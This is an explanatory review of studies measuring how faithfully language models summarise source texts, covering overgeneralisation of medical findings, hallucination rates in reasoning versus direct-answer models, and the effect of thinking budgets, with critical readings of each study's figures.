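- It can drop the limits on who or what the result covers. One abstract reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin did. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations.
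- It can change the past tense to the present, for example from "was associated with a lower risk" to "lowers the risk".
- It can turn a finding into a recommendation. One abstract called its results relevant to clinical practice and supportive of the Mediterranean diet for preventing further heart trouble. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet should be considered as a preferred approach for patients with cardiovascular disease.

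They labelled each original and summary "generalised" if its conclusions contained at least one of these features, and "restricted" otherwise. Many originals were already generalised, including 54% of the 200 abstracts, so the researchers compared the rate of generalised texts among each model's summaries with the rate among the originals it had summarised.

All ten models summarised the 100 medical abstracts, which allows a comparison on identical material. Of the originals, 20 were generalised. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the counts were:

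| Family | Generalised summaries out of 100, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34, GPT-4 Turbo 50, ChatGPT-4o 65, ChatGPT-4.5 41 |
| Llama | Llama 2 70B 51, Llama 3.3 70B 89 |
| Claude | Claude 2 19, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek 46 |

The Llama comparison is the best controlled, because both models have 70 billion parameters and the researchers accessed them in the same way and at the same temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. The newer model still generalised in 38 more of the 100 summaries. Because the models are the same size, the difference probably comes from something in the newer model's training.

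ChatGPT-4.5 breaks the pattern, with fewer generalised summaries than either ChatGPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo. Peters and Chin-Yee note that it was still a research preview when they tested it. Claude was the most faithful family in this test, but it also became less faithful, with generalised summaries rising from 19 in the oldest version to 40 in the newest. It is usually described as another exception because none of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts in the main analysis.

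Peters and Chin-Yee found generalised conclusions in 20% of the medical abstracts and 89% of Llama 3.3's summaries, about four and a half times the share. They report that the summaries were 39 times as likely to contain one. The study's most striking ratios, including this one, are easy to misread because they compare odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25, for the abstracts and 89 to 11, or about 8, for the summaries. That is a ratio of about 32, which the researchers' statistical adjustments raise to 39.

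#### Comparison with human summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether people also broaden findings by comparing the models' summaries with those in NEJM Journal Watch, a service in which medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. The experts' summaries of the 100 full articles were not significantly more general than the articles themselves. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Live Science reported this as chatbots being "five times more likely to oversimplify", but the figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

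The gap was much wider for the newer models. Compared with the experts, the odds were about 17 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times as high for DeepSeek. They were about twice as high for GPT-4 Turbo, the older model in this part of the study, when the researchers used it through OpenAI's programming interface.

The researchers also used GPT-4 Turbo through the ChatGPT website in three separate rounds, and the odds were then about 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5 times as high as for the experts. Both the access method and chance therefore seem to have affected the result. Since the researchers used most of the newer models through websites and most of the older ones through programming interfaces, the access method may explain some of the difference between generations. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had much higher odds than GPT-4 Turbo did even in its worst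 round, and the Llama models differed so much under the same conditions.

#### Prompts and settings

The request for accuracy made summaries worse overall, but it affected some models far more than others. On the medical abstracts, DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80. Llama 3.3, which had little room to get worse, rose from 89 to 93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31 to 24.

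Another prompt told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step. It made no significant difference overall, though DeepSeek's figure rose from 46 to 68 and Llama 3.3's fell from 89 to 76. The prompt can therefore change how models rank. DeepSeek was more faithful than ChatGPT-4o by 19 summaries in 100 with a plain request, but less faithful by seven with the request for accuracy.

At a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. People who use a chatbot's website usually can't change the temperature.

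#### How far the result reaches

The study measured only whether summaries overgeneralised a paper's conclusions. It did not count invented facts, wrong numbers or omissions, so a newer model could overgeneralise more often and still make fewer errors in total. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who summarise science should use Claude or consider older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their evidence supports this advice for avoiding overgeneralisation, but an older model may be more likely to misread a paper.

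PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* lists other limits: the researchers tried only a few prompts, relied mostly on medical research and compared the models with experts writing for experts. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate, might compare less favourably with the models. Their main analysis controls for temperature, prompt and test round, but not for summary length. A longer summary contains more conclusions, and so has more chances to include a generalised one.

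The results differ from those of FACTS Grounding partly because the two tests count different things. Claude did best in Peters and Chin-Yee's test but scored below Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 on FACTS Grounding, which is Google's test. Peters and Chin-Yee count a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an error, but a judge model could reasonably accept it in FACTS Grounding. FACTS Grounding also penalises unhelpful responses, while Peters and Chin-Yee's test does not consider helpfulness. A developer could therefore train a model to write direct and useful answers and raise its FACTS Grounding score while its summaries of medical trials became more sweeping.

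### Products that summarise the news

Tests of commercial assistants are weaker evidence about the models inside them. Peters and Chin-Yee cite an evaluation that found misrepresentations in 15% of news summaries by GPT models, 17% by Perplexity, 27% by Copilot and 34% by Gemini. Copilot is a Microsoft product built on OpenAI's GPT models, so the difference between 15% and 27% may be due more to how Microsoft finds articles and instructs the model than to the model's capability.

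The same problem affects comparisons over time. An assistant that searches the web can misreport a story because it retrieved the wrong article, an outdated one or only part of one. The company can change its search system, its instructions or the model at any time, often without telling users. Users benefit when an assistant's error rate falls, whatever the cause, but the fall alone is no evidence that the newer model is more faithful to the text it receives.

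## Are reasoning models more faithful?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as an earlier direct-answer model, DeepSeek-V3. R1 did very well on hard reasoning problems but badly on Vectara's test, in which models summarise short articles. According to Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, R1's hallucination rate was 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for V3.

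A later and much larger test found a smaller difference. Turning on thinking in models where it is optional made their summaries cover more of the source and left them about as faithful. The clearest losses in faithfulness appeared in pairs of models that also differed in other training.

### DeepSeek-R1 on short articles

Vectara had both models summarise the articles from its leaderboard and scored the summaries with HHEM 2.1, a version of its own small detector. It then scored them again with the method that Google developed for FACTS Grounding, using two language models at a time as judges. To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, it did the same for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and for GPT-4o. These were the hallucination rates:

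| Detector | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |

R1 did worse than V3 with every detector, but the gap was 10.4 points with HHEM and only 1.1 to 1.4 points with the pairs of language models used as judges. The judges' percentages are all close to multiples of 0.1, which suggests that the test used about 1,000 articles. If so, HHEM flagged about 100 more summaries by R1 than by V3, while each pair of judges flagged only 11 to 14 more, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

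Most of R1's summaries scored well even on HHEM, which rates each summary from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (faithful). The median score was 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3. But R1's scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.23 compared with 0.06, so the problem was limited to a minority of its summaries. Vectara guessed that many of these were borderline cases. That would explain why the language models judged most of them faithful, though with such varied scores, some were probably clear failures.

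Among OpenAI's models, HHEM flagged o1's summaries more often than GPT-4o's, but all three pairs of judges flagged o1's less often. None of these differences exceeds about nine articles. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes models less faithful. It also suggested that HHEM might be the better detector, but confirming that would require human labels for the same summaries.

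### A larger test on conversations

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* tested 28 models on OmniCSEval, a benchmark of 1,800 English conversations. It has 300 conversations from each of six settings: everyday chat, customer service, healthcare, media interviews, meetings and screenplays. They range from 128 to about 32,000 tokens. The researchers gave every model the same one-line request for a summary at a temperature of 0, and collected 50,400 summaries.

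They then had DeepSeek-V3.2, with its thinking switched off, split the summaries into about 1.1 million claims, roughly 22 per summary. Three other models checked that each claim appeared in the summary, and the researchers discarded the 0.22% that at least two rejected. DeepSeek-V3.2 compared the remaining claims with the conversation. A model's faithfulness score is its claim precision, averaged over its summaries.

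The researchers measured completeness against a list of key facts for each conversation. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the lists and then reviewed its own choices. Where the review reversed a choice, two of the researchers judged the fact independently, and it stayed only if both agreed to keep it. The final lists contain 27,631 key facts. The researchers also scored conciseness, the share of a summary's sentences that convey at least one key fact.

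None of the models used in the evaluation was among the 28 under test, so no model graded its own work. But DeepSeek-V3.2 is a later relative of V3 and R1, so some bias toward models from the same family remains possible.

#### How good was the judge?

Three graduate students checked 2,625 claims from 120 of the summaries, and each claim got the label that most of them chose. Their agreement was 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Against these labels, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a balanced accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o. This may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because the students could consult other language models about difficult claims.

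The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, must accept nearly all supported claims, because the best models scored above 96%. A judge that accepted only 87% of supported claims could hardly give any model more than 87%. Since its balanced accuracy was 87.1%, DeepSeek-V3.2 must also accept about a quarter of unsupported claims. If those error rates hold for every model, the real gaps in claim precision are about a third larger than the measured gaps.

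The ranking doesn't depend heavily on this one judge. The researchers rescored 8,400 summaries with two other models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2, and the faithfulness rankings still agreed strongly, even though all 28 models scored close together, between 91.0% and 96.4%.

### Which pairs isolate reasoning?

Some of the models in OmniCSEval are hybrids, which can answer with or without thinking. Others come as separate reasoning and direct-answer models, which can differ in much more than whether they think first:

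| Reasoning and direct-answer versions | Completeness | Faithfulness | Difference in faithfulness | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on and off | 56.8% and 50.9% | 92.6% and 92.9% | −0.3 | Nothing |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on and off | 60.0% and 55.2% | 93.8% and 94.2% | −0.4 | Nothing |
| GLM-4.6, thinking on and off | 61.7% and 57.3% | 95.5% and 95.5% | 0.0 | Nothing |
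| Qwen3-235B Thinking and Instruct | 68.9% and 59.8% | 93.9% and 95.3% | −1.4 | Training |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | 71.7% and 60.1% | 95.7% and 96.2% | −0.5 | Training, and two months between versions |
| GLM-Z1-9B and GLM-4-9B | 54.1% and 42.2% | 91.0% and 93.3% | −2.3 | Training, and ten months between versions |
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 81.7% and 59.6% | 96.4% and 96.3% | +0.1 | A different generation of model |

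(The researchers report R1's overall faithfulness as 95.7% in their discussion and 95.3% in their main results. Its scores in the six settings average 95.7%, so the lower figure is probably a slip.)

The three hybrids give the cleanest evidence, because each comparison uses one model in two modes. Thinking raised their completeness by 4.4 to 5.9 points and lowered their faithfulness by at most 0.4. These results offer little support for the researchers' conclusion that reasoning increases the risk of hallucination, and the larger losses in faithfulness come from separately trained models.

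Among the rest, Qwen3-235B comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its reasoning and non-reasoning versions have the same number of parameters and date from the same month, but they are separate models, so training may have changed how the reasoning version writes as well as whether it thinks first. Comparing R1 with V3 raises the same problem. DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers, then trained it further on examples to make its output more readable.

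Some evidence suggests that these training choices matter. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey published in 2026, describes research in which reasoning models hallucinated less when developers combined training on examples with reinforcement learning, and more when they used only one of the two. That research concerns hallucination in general rather than summaries, but it gives a reason to doubt that a loss of faithfulness in one separately trained model is strong evidence about the effect of thinking itself.

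The GPT-5 comparison is the least informative. GPT-5 and GPT-4o scored almost the same, and the difference was not statistically significant. But GPT-4o did unusually well for a direct-answer model. If the researchers had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.1, a newer direct-answer model that scored 95.2%, reasoning would have seemed to raise the score by 1.2 points.

#### Half a point or ten?

OmniCSEval found a statistically significant gap between R1 and V3, but it was only half a point, compared with the ten points Vectara measured with HHEM. The gaps differ partly because Vectara counted summaries with an error, while OmniCSEval counts individual claims. If every summary contained 22 claims and errors fell at random, a claim precision of 96.2% would leave 57% of summaries with at least one unsupported claim, and a precision of 95.7% would leave 62%, a gap of about five points.

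The two tests also used different versions of the models. Vectara tested R1 soon after its release, whereas OmniCSEval used the May 2025 version of R1 and the March 2025 version of V3. DeepSeek may have made R1 more faithful in the meantime, but the tests differ in too many other ways to show whether it did.

A small loss of faithfulness may also be worth accepting in exchange for a more complete summary. R1's summaries of the conversations contained 71.7% of the key facts, compared with 60.1% for V3. Someone catching up on a missed meeting might reasonably choose R1, while a doctor who will act on individual statements in a summary might prefer V3.

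### Results by setting and size

On customer service conversations, the reasoning version was less faithful in all four of the pairs below. The other five settings gave mixed results. The table gives each pair's faithfulness, with the reasoning version first:

| Setting | Average length in tokens | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3-235B | R1 and V3 | GPT-5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 215 | 92.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 91.7 | 93.8 / 93.5 | 93.1 / 93.9 |
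| Customer service | 266 | 94.8 / 95.2 | 93.3 / 95.7 | 95.6 / 96.3 | 95.8 / 96.1 |
| Healthcare | 1,074 | 96.4 / 95.6 | 93.8 / 95.8 | 95.6 / 96.2 | 96.5 / 96.5 |
| Media interviews | 1,683 | 97.2 / 95.9 | 94.2 / 96.4 | 95.8 / 96.6 | 97.5 / 96.7 |
| Meetings | 10,261 | 97.3 / 97.8 | 96.3 / 96.7 | 97.0 / 97.9 | 98.2 / 97.6 |
| Screenplays | 12,868 | 95.4 / 95.5 | 95.4 / 95.6 | 96.4 / 96.7 | 97.1 / 96.8 |

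The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B did worse in all six settings, and R1 did worse than V3 in five. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in the three settings with the longest conversations but not in the other three. GLM-4.6 did better with thinking on healthcare and interviews and slightly worse on everything else.

All eight models did worst on everyday chat, even though it had the shortest conversations. The researchers attribute this to its informal, open-ended style. The scoring method probably contributes too, because short conversations produce short summaries, and each unsupported claim lowers a short summary's score more. One unsupported claim takes ten points off a summary of ten claims, but only 2.5 off a summary of 40.

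Thinking had a much clearer effect on completeness, especially in long conversations. In everyday chat, R1 included 86.4% of the key facts and V3 included 82.1%. In meetings, the figures were 53.9% and 34.2%. GPT-5 included 80.7% of the key facts from meetings, compared with 36.5% for GPT-4o, and was also slightly more faithful.

Size affected faithfulness more consistently than thinking did. Without thinking, Qwen3 scored 92.9% with 8 billion parameters, 94.2% with 14 billion and 95.3% with 235 billion. With thinking, it scored 92.6%, 93.8% and 93.9%, so nearly all of the gain came between the two smaller models. Size may not account for the whole rise, because the 235-billion-parameter versions are also three months newer.

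Scores also rise with model size in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, from 93.1% for nano to 95.8% for mini and 96.4% for the full model. But GPT-4.1 mini scored 95.5%, slightly above the full GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored half a percentage point above Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Models that wrote more intermediate text were not generally more faithful. GPT-5 nano wrote the most of any reasoning model in the test but was among the less faithful. GLM-4.6 wrote more than GPT-5 and scored lower on both faithfulness and completeness. GLM-4.6 also wrote more intermediate text for simple conversations than for complicated ones. Comparisons between different models can't show what would happen if one model wrote more intermediate text.

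### Comparisons with human summaries

In *Reasoning or Not?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a broader disadvantage for reasoning models. They compared R1 with V3, o1 with GPT-4o, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B on summaries of messenger chats, spoken dialogues, Chinese customer service conversations and meetings. The direct-answer model scored better on nearly every automatic measure.

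Most of those measures reward similarity to a summary written by a person. On the messenger chats, V3 scored 47.2 and R1 scored 43.9 on a measure of shared words. But a summary can differ from the human one and still be faithful, and the human summaries in such collections are often poor. OmniCSEval scored the human summaries that came with its conversations and found that the source supported only 81.6% of their claims, and that they included only 39.1% of the key facts. GPT-4.1 nano, which the paper considered the weakest small direct-answer model, scored 93.4% and 42.6% respectively.

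Jin and colleagues also put worked examples in the prompts for three of the four collections. They chose the number of examples by testing what suited GPT-4o, one of the direct-answer models in the comparison. This may have further disadvantaged the reasoning models.

A second part of the study bears more directly on faithfulness. Three language models ranked summaries of 100 messenger chats for consistency, which Jin and colleagues defined as accuracy to the dialogue without unsupported details. R1 ranked below V3, and QwQ-32B below Qwen2.5-32B, while o1 and GPT-4o were about level. But the judges were V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, the three direct-answer models in the comparison. Jin and colleagues also told them to rank the summaries by how well each matched the human-written one. The result for R1 and V3 therefore agrees with the other tests but only weakly confirms them.

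One of the study's examples shows how easily a wordy summary can be mistaken for an unfaithful one. In a group chat, Oli reports a car accident on Circle Drive and adds that he tried to get to the Circle Mall. V3's summary mentions only the accident, its location and that no one died. R1's summary also covers who told whom and how one of them reacted. Jin and colleagues mark a passage about the mall in R1's thinking as a possible hallucination, but Oli says exactly that in the chat. R1 did infer that the accident was near the mall, but so did the person who wrote the reference summary. R1's summary is longer than it needs to be, but the chat supports nearly everything in it.

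### Choosing between sources

Reasoning models look better on a task that requires deciding which documents to trust. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used GPT-4o to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. Some imitated reliable sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and *The New York Times*, and others imitated Reddit posts, fan fiction, the anonymous forum 4chan or unsigned conspiracy theories. Each document carried a label showing its supposed source, and the prompt told the models to discard the less trustworthy documents. Because the subjects did not exist, the models could not answer from memory.

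The test has three tasks:

- **Ignoring a bad source.** The model receives a question that only an unreliable document answers, and should reply that it doesn't know.
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should use the reliable one.
- **Writing a summary.** The model receives one reliable and one unreliable document, and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable one.

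Averaging the published error rates over the different sources gives these results:

| Model | Ignoring a bad source | Resolving a contradiction | Writing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (direct-answer) | 99.5% | 20.3% | 40.8% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 98.7% | 4.2% | 36.0% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 97.4% | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 99.7% | 5.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 51.8% | 9.3% | 23.2% |

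The reasoning models were clearly better at resolving contradictions. Ahdritz and Kleiman write that these models did much better on all three tasks, but their figures don't support this for OpenAI's reasoning models. On the first task, those models gave the unreliable answer almost every time, as GPT-4o did. When writing summaries, o3 did worse than GPT-4o with 11 of the 12 combinations of sources, although one of those differences was under a point.

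Even a clearly better score on this test would not show that a model is more faithful. If a summary repeats a detail from a piece of fan fiction in the prompt, the model has trusted the wrong document, but a document it received still supports the detail. A model could be excellent at rejecting fan fiction and still add the pineal gland to a summary of the melatonin trial. The test also can't isolate the effect of thinking, because Ahdritz and Kleiman did not run any model both with and without it.

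The intermediate text suggests how thinking might help and how it can fail. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source and that it should use the story's contents only if another document confirmed them. No other document did, but while drafting, the model mentioned that the agency might offer grants for local projects, and its final summary named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a common failure, in which the model gradually loses track of its own warnings.

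Unsupported material can also begin in the model's reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) examined small reasoning models that answered questions about a supplied passage. It reports that these models tend to have more severe problems with unsupported content, and that the problems are worse in the intermediate steps than in the answers. A model can therefore reach a correct answer through steps that the passage doesn't support. An invented step doesn't harm a summary if the model leaves it out of the final text, but a summary has room for many more details than a short answer, so invented details may be more likely to appear in it.

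### A ranking of 37 models

*A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, also appears to favour reasoning. It ranks 37 models by how well they avoid hallucinations, and its summary of the results states that reasoning models do better than general-purpose ones. GPT-5 with thinking came first, and the reasoning version of Claude 4 Opus came third, one place above the ordinary version.

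The final score averages two very different things. The "factual" half tests whether a model recalls facts correctly and notices false premises. The "faithful" half tests whether it follows instructions and stays consistent with the material in the prompt. Separating the two changes the picture (higher is better):

| Direct-answer and reasoning versions | Factual score | Faithful score |
|---|---|---|
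| Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) | 64 and 73 | 96 and 92 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) | 57 and 60 | 88 and 84 |
| Qwen 3 and Qwen 3 (Thinking) | 51 and 55 | 76 and 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 49 and 52 | 80 and 68 |
| Grok 3 and Grok 3 (Thinking) | 36 and 29 | 84 and 76 |

The reasoning version had the higher factual score in four of the five pairs, but it never had the higher faithful score. Claude's overall improvement, from 80 to 83, came entirely from a higher factual score.

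The losses in the faithful half may be less serious than they look. Every faithful score in the ranking is a multiple of four, as it would be on a test with 25 equally weighted items. If HKU Business School used such a test, one item separates the two versions of Claude, and three separate V3 from R1. Formatting mistakes and missed instructions also lower the score, so a model could lose points without adding anything unsupported.

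HKU Business School's ranking also differs sharply from that of FACTS Grounding, Google's stricter test. HKU gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini faithfulness scores of 100 and 96, but both scored below 40% on FACTS Grounding. A model can therefore follow instructions well and still fail most of a test like Google's.

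## Does more thinking make the same model more faithful?

Letting a model think for longer has not reliably made its summaries more faithful. Yuan and Zhang (2025) found in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* that GPT-5 was the most faithful of 12 systems, but its scores fell as they raised its thinking setting. Prompts that made GPT-4.1 reason in steps also tended to lower its scores, although some of those scores look wrong.

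### Why test a single model?

Changing only a model's thinking budget keeps its parameters and training the same, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and V3 differ in both. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) therefore compares one model with thinking on and off. The answer without thinking is the baseline, so researchers can count how often thinking turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

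The thinking budget is an imperfect control, though. Some models accept a limit in tokens and others a label such as "low" or "high". *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the label had only a modest effect on the length of models' reasoning, and almost none on arithmetic, probably because the label caps how much a model may write while its training determines how much it does write. Models also differ in how much they adjust their thinking to the task. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* found that Kimi-K2-Thinking wrote less reasoning for simpler conversations, whereas R1 wrote about the same amount for all of them. Two experiments that both go from "low" to "high" may therefore test very different increases in thinking.

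### Eight ways to make GPT-4.1 reason

Researchers can also make a direct-answer model reason by telling it to work in stages. Yuan and Zhang compared eight such strategies on GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt that asked for a concise and accurate summary with no outside information. They used 100 documents from each of eight collections: news articles, sets of related news articles, messenger chats, Reddit posts, how-to guides, scientific papers, book chapters, and tables from papers.

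The strategies belong to three families:

- **Gathering material.** Before or while it writes, the model picks out key sentences, answers questions about the document, identifies the main people, dates and events, or cites the sentences that support each part of the summary.
- **Organising.** The model writes a plan and follows it, or splits the document into chunks, summarises each one and merges the results.
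- **Reviewing.** The model criticises and revises its draft, or writes three drafts and chooses the best.

One of the how-to guides, on cutting vegetables into thin sticks, shows how the split-and-merge strategy can go wrong. The model divides a document into chunks and writes a short summary of each, with a few supporting facts. It then merges these into one summary using a second prompt. As published, that prompt contains the partial summaries and the facts but not the original document, so the model cannot look up a detail it dropped earlier. In the guide, pieces for cooking should be 2–3 inches long, but pieces for eating raw can be a little longer. The final summary gave 2–3 inches as the length for all the sticks. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 kept the distinction.

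Extracting sentences first caused a different problem. The sentences the model chose left out the last step, in which the cook cuts the slices into sticks, so the summary did too.

Yuan and Zhang scored faithfulness with SummaC, the sentence-matching detector by Laban and colleagues, and AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether the information in two texts agrees. They also used BERTScore, which measures how close a summary is in meaning to one written by a person. All the scores below are out of 100. The last column shows what happened when they added two worked examples to each prompt:

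| System | BERTScore | SummaC | AlignScore | AlignScore with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | | | | |
| Plain prompt | 85.2 | 34.1 | 72.2 | 57.6 |
| Identify key details | 84.9 | 33.0 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Extract, then write | 86.1 | 33.8 | 61.7 | 59.5 |
| Answer questions, then write | 85.2 | 32.1 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Cite sentences | 86.1 | 33.6 | 62.2 | 59.7 |
| Plan, then write | 84.9 | 29.5 | 60.3 | 60.6 |
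| Split and merge | 85.1 | 30.7 | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Draft and revise | 85.7 | 31.7 | 60.1 | 59.5 |
| Choose from three drafts | 86.2 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| **Reasoning models, plain prompt** | | | | |
| o1 | 83.8 | 33.7 | 65.7 | 65.4 |
| o3 | 83.8 | 32.8 | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5 | 82.5 | 34.5 | 72.9 | 70.0 |

Without examples, all eight strategies scored below the plain prompt on both detectors. With two examples, they all still scored below it on SummaC, but on AlignScore the plain prompt scored lowest of all 12 systems.

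#### A trade-off with quality?

The systems whose summaries most resembled the human-written ones tended to be less faithful. Across all 12 systems, the correlation between BERTScore (similarity) and AlignScore (faithfulness) was −0.685. If the two scores were unrelated, a correlation that strong would occur about 1.4% of the time. Yuan and Zhang describe this as a trade-off between quality and faithfulness.

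That description is right only if resembling a human summary makes a summary good, which is doubtful because the human summaries in such collections are often poor. Formatting may also affect the resemblance. GPT-5 summarised the vegetable guide as a bulleted list, although the prompt forbade lists, while the human summary used ordinary sentences. The reasoning models also account for much of the correlation. Among the nine GPT-4.1 systems, the published averages give a correlation of only about −0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with nine points.

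#### Scores that look wrong

Some of the AlignScore results are hard to believe. When GPT-4.1 chooses from three drafts, all of them were written with the plain prompt, at a higher temperature. Yet on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, this strategy scored 6.4, compared with 83.5 for the plain prompt. The SummaC score fell much less on the same articles, from 45.5 to 40.4. Excluding these articles, the strategy would trail the plain prompt by 2.9 points on AlignScore instead of 12.2. Three other strategies (citing, planning and revising) also scored below 12 on AlignScore for these articles.

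The remaining strategies, apart from split and merge, have a different problem, because some results are probably under the wrong heading. On book chapters without examples, eight of the 12 systems scored between 96 and 99, while o1 and the strategies of identifying details, extracting sentences and answering questions scored between 67 and 73. Those lower scores look like the results with two examples, where every system scored between 65 and 79. For identifying details, the faithfulness scores with and without examples are identical to two decimal places on all eight collections.

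Seven of the eight strategies therefore have at least some suspicious scores, and the correlation of −0.685 depends on those scores. The safer conclusion is that the strategies did not make GPT-4.1 clearly more faithful. It is uncertain how much harm they did, if any.

### GPT-5 at different thinking settings

GPT-5 has neither problem, and it had the highest average on both detectors, with and without examples. But without examples, it led GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt by only 0.7 points on AlignScore and 0.4 on SummaC, and GPT-4.1 had the higher SummaC score on four of the eight collections. With two examples, GPT-5 led by 12.5 points on AlignScore, mainly because GPT-4.1's score fell much more than GPT-5's.

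GPT-5 may have scored well partly because it stayed close to the wording of its sources. Yuan and Zhang measured abstractiveness, which is how far a summary rewords its source instead of copying phrases from it. GPT-5 had the lowest average abstractiveness of the 12 systems. The two organising strategies were among the most abstractive and had the lowest SummaC scores.

These comparisons used GPT-5's medium thinking setting. Yuan and Zhang then varied the setting from minimal to high on how-to guides, scientific papers and tables. Both faithfulness scores fell as the setting rose, and AlignScore fell more steeply than SummaC. Resemblance to the human summaries stayed about the same. Yuan and Zhang suggest that the model "over-thinks" the document and fills gaps that do not need filling.

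GPT-5 was the most faithful system, but it became less faithful when it thought more. If extra thinking lowers its scores, extra thinking cannot explain its lead. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many other ways, and OpenAI may have trained it to keep closer to a supplied text. The test also can't rule out that a little thinking helps and more does harm, because it started at "minimal" rather than zero. Either way, GPT-5's good results are no reason to expect better summaries from its highest setting.

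### What human readers found

Two PhD students rated summaries by five of the systems from 1 to 5. They read summaries of scientific papers, tables and how-to guides. A GPT-based judge rated the same systems on all eight collections:

| System | Faithfulness, human | Faithfulness, model judge | Completeness, human | Conciseness, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.42 | 4.96 | 4.48 | 3.17 |
| Choose from three drafts | 4.27 | 4.99 | 3.72 | 4.20 |
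| Plain prompt | 4.22 | 4.97 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Split and merge | 4.22 | 4.98 | 3.83 | 3.77 |
| Extract, then write | 3.98 | 4.99 | 2.77 | 4.42 |

The students rated GPT-5 highest for faithfulness and extract-then-write lowest. The judge gave every system a nearly perfect score, with GPT-5 slightly below the rest. These scores are too close to be useful for choosing between the systems.

The students' ratings also cast doubt on some of the paper's advice. Yuan and Zhang recommend extract-then-write as the most faithful choice for how-to guides without examples. It had an AlignScore of 88.5 on those guides, compared with 40.7 for the plain prompt, but it is one of the strategies whose scores look misplaced. The students rated the plain prompt more faithful on the same guides, giving it 4.60, compared with 4.25 for extract-then-write and 4.45 for GPT-5.

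The human study was probably very small. All 45 of its averages for individual collections are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if the two students had each given whole-number ratings to ten summaries per system. In that case, GPT-5's overall lead of 0.20 over the plain prompt is a total of 12 points across 60 ratings, and different ratings on a few disputed summaries could erase it.

The students did not compare GPT-5's thinking settings, so the finding that its faithfulness falls with more thinking depends on the two detectors, which can disagree.

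### Gemini 2.5 Flash at three budgets

To see whether the result held outside OpenAI's models, Yuan and Zhang gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the plain prompt with thinking budgets of 0, 256 and 1,024 tokens. The scores are again out of 100:

| Detector and thinking budget | News articles | Scientific papers | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SummaC** | | | |
| 0 | 32.2 | 48.3 | 30.7 |
| 256 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 29.4 |
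| 1,024 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 29.6 |
| **AlignScore** | | | |
| 0 | 49.2 | 87.8 | 98.9 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 97.6 | 99.4 |
| 1,024 | 52.8 | 74.7 | 98.7 |

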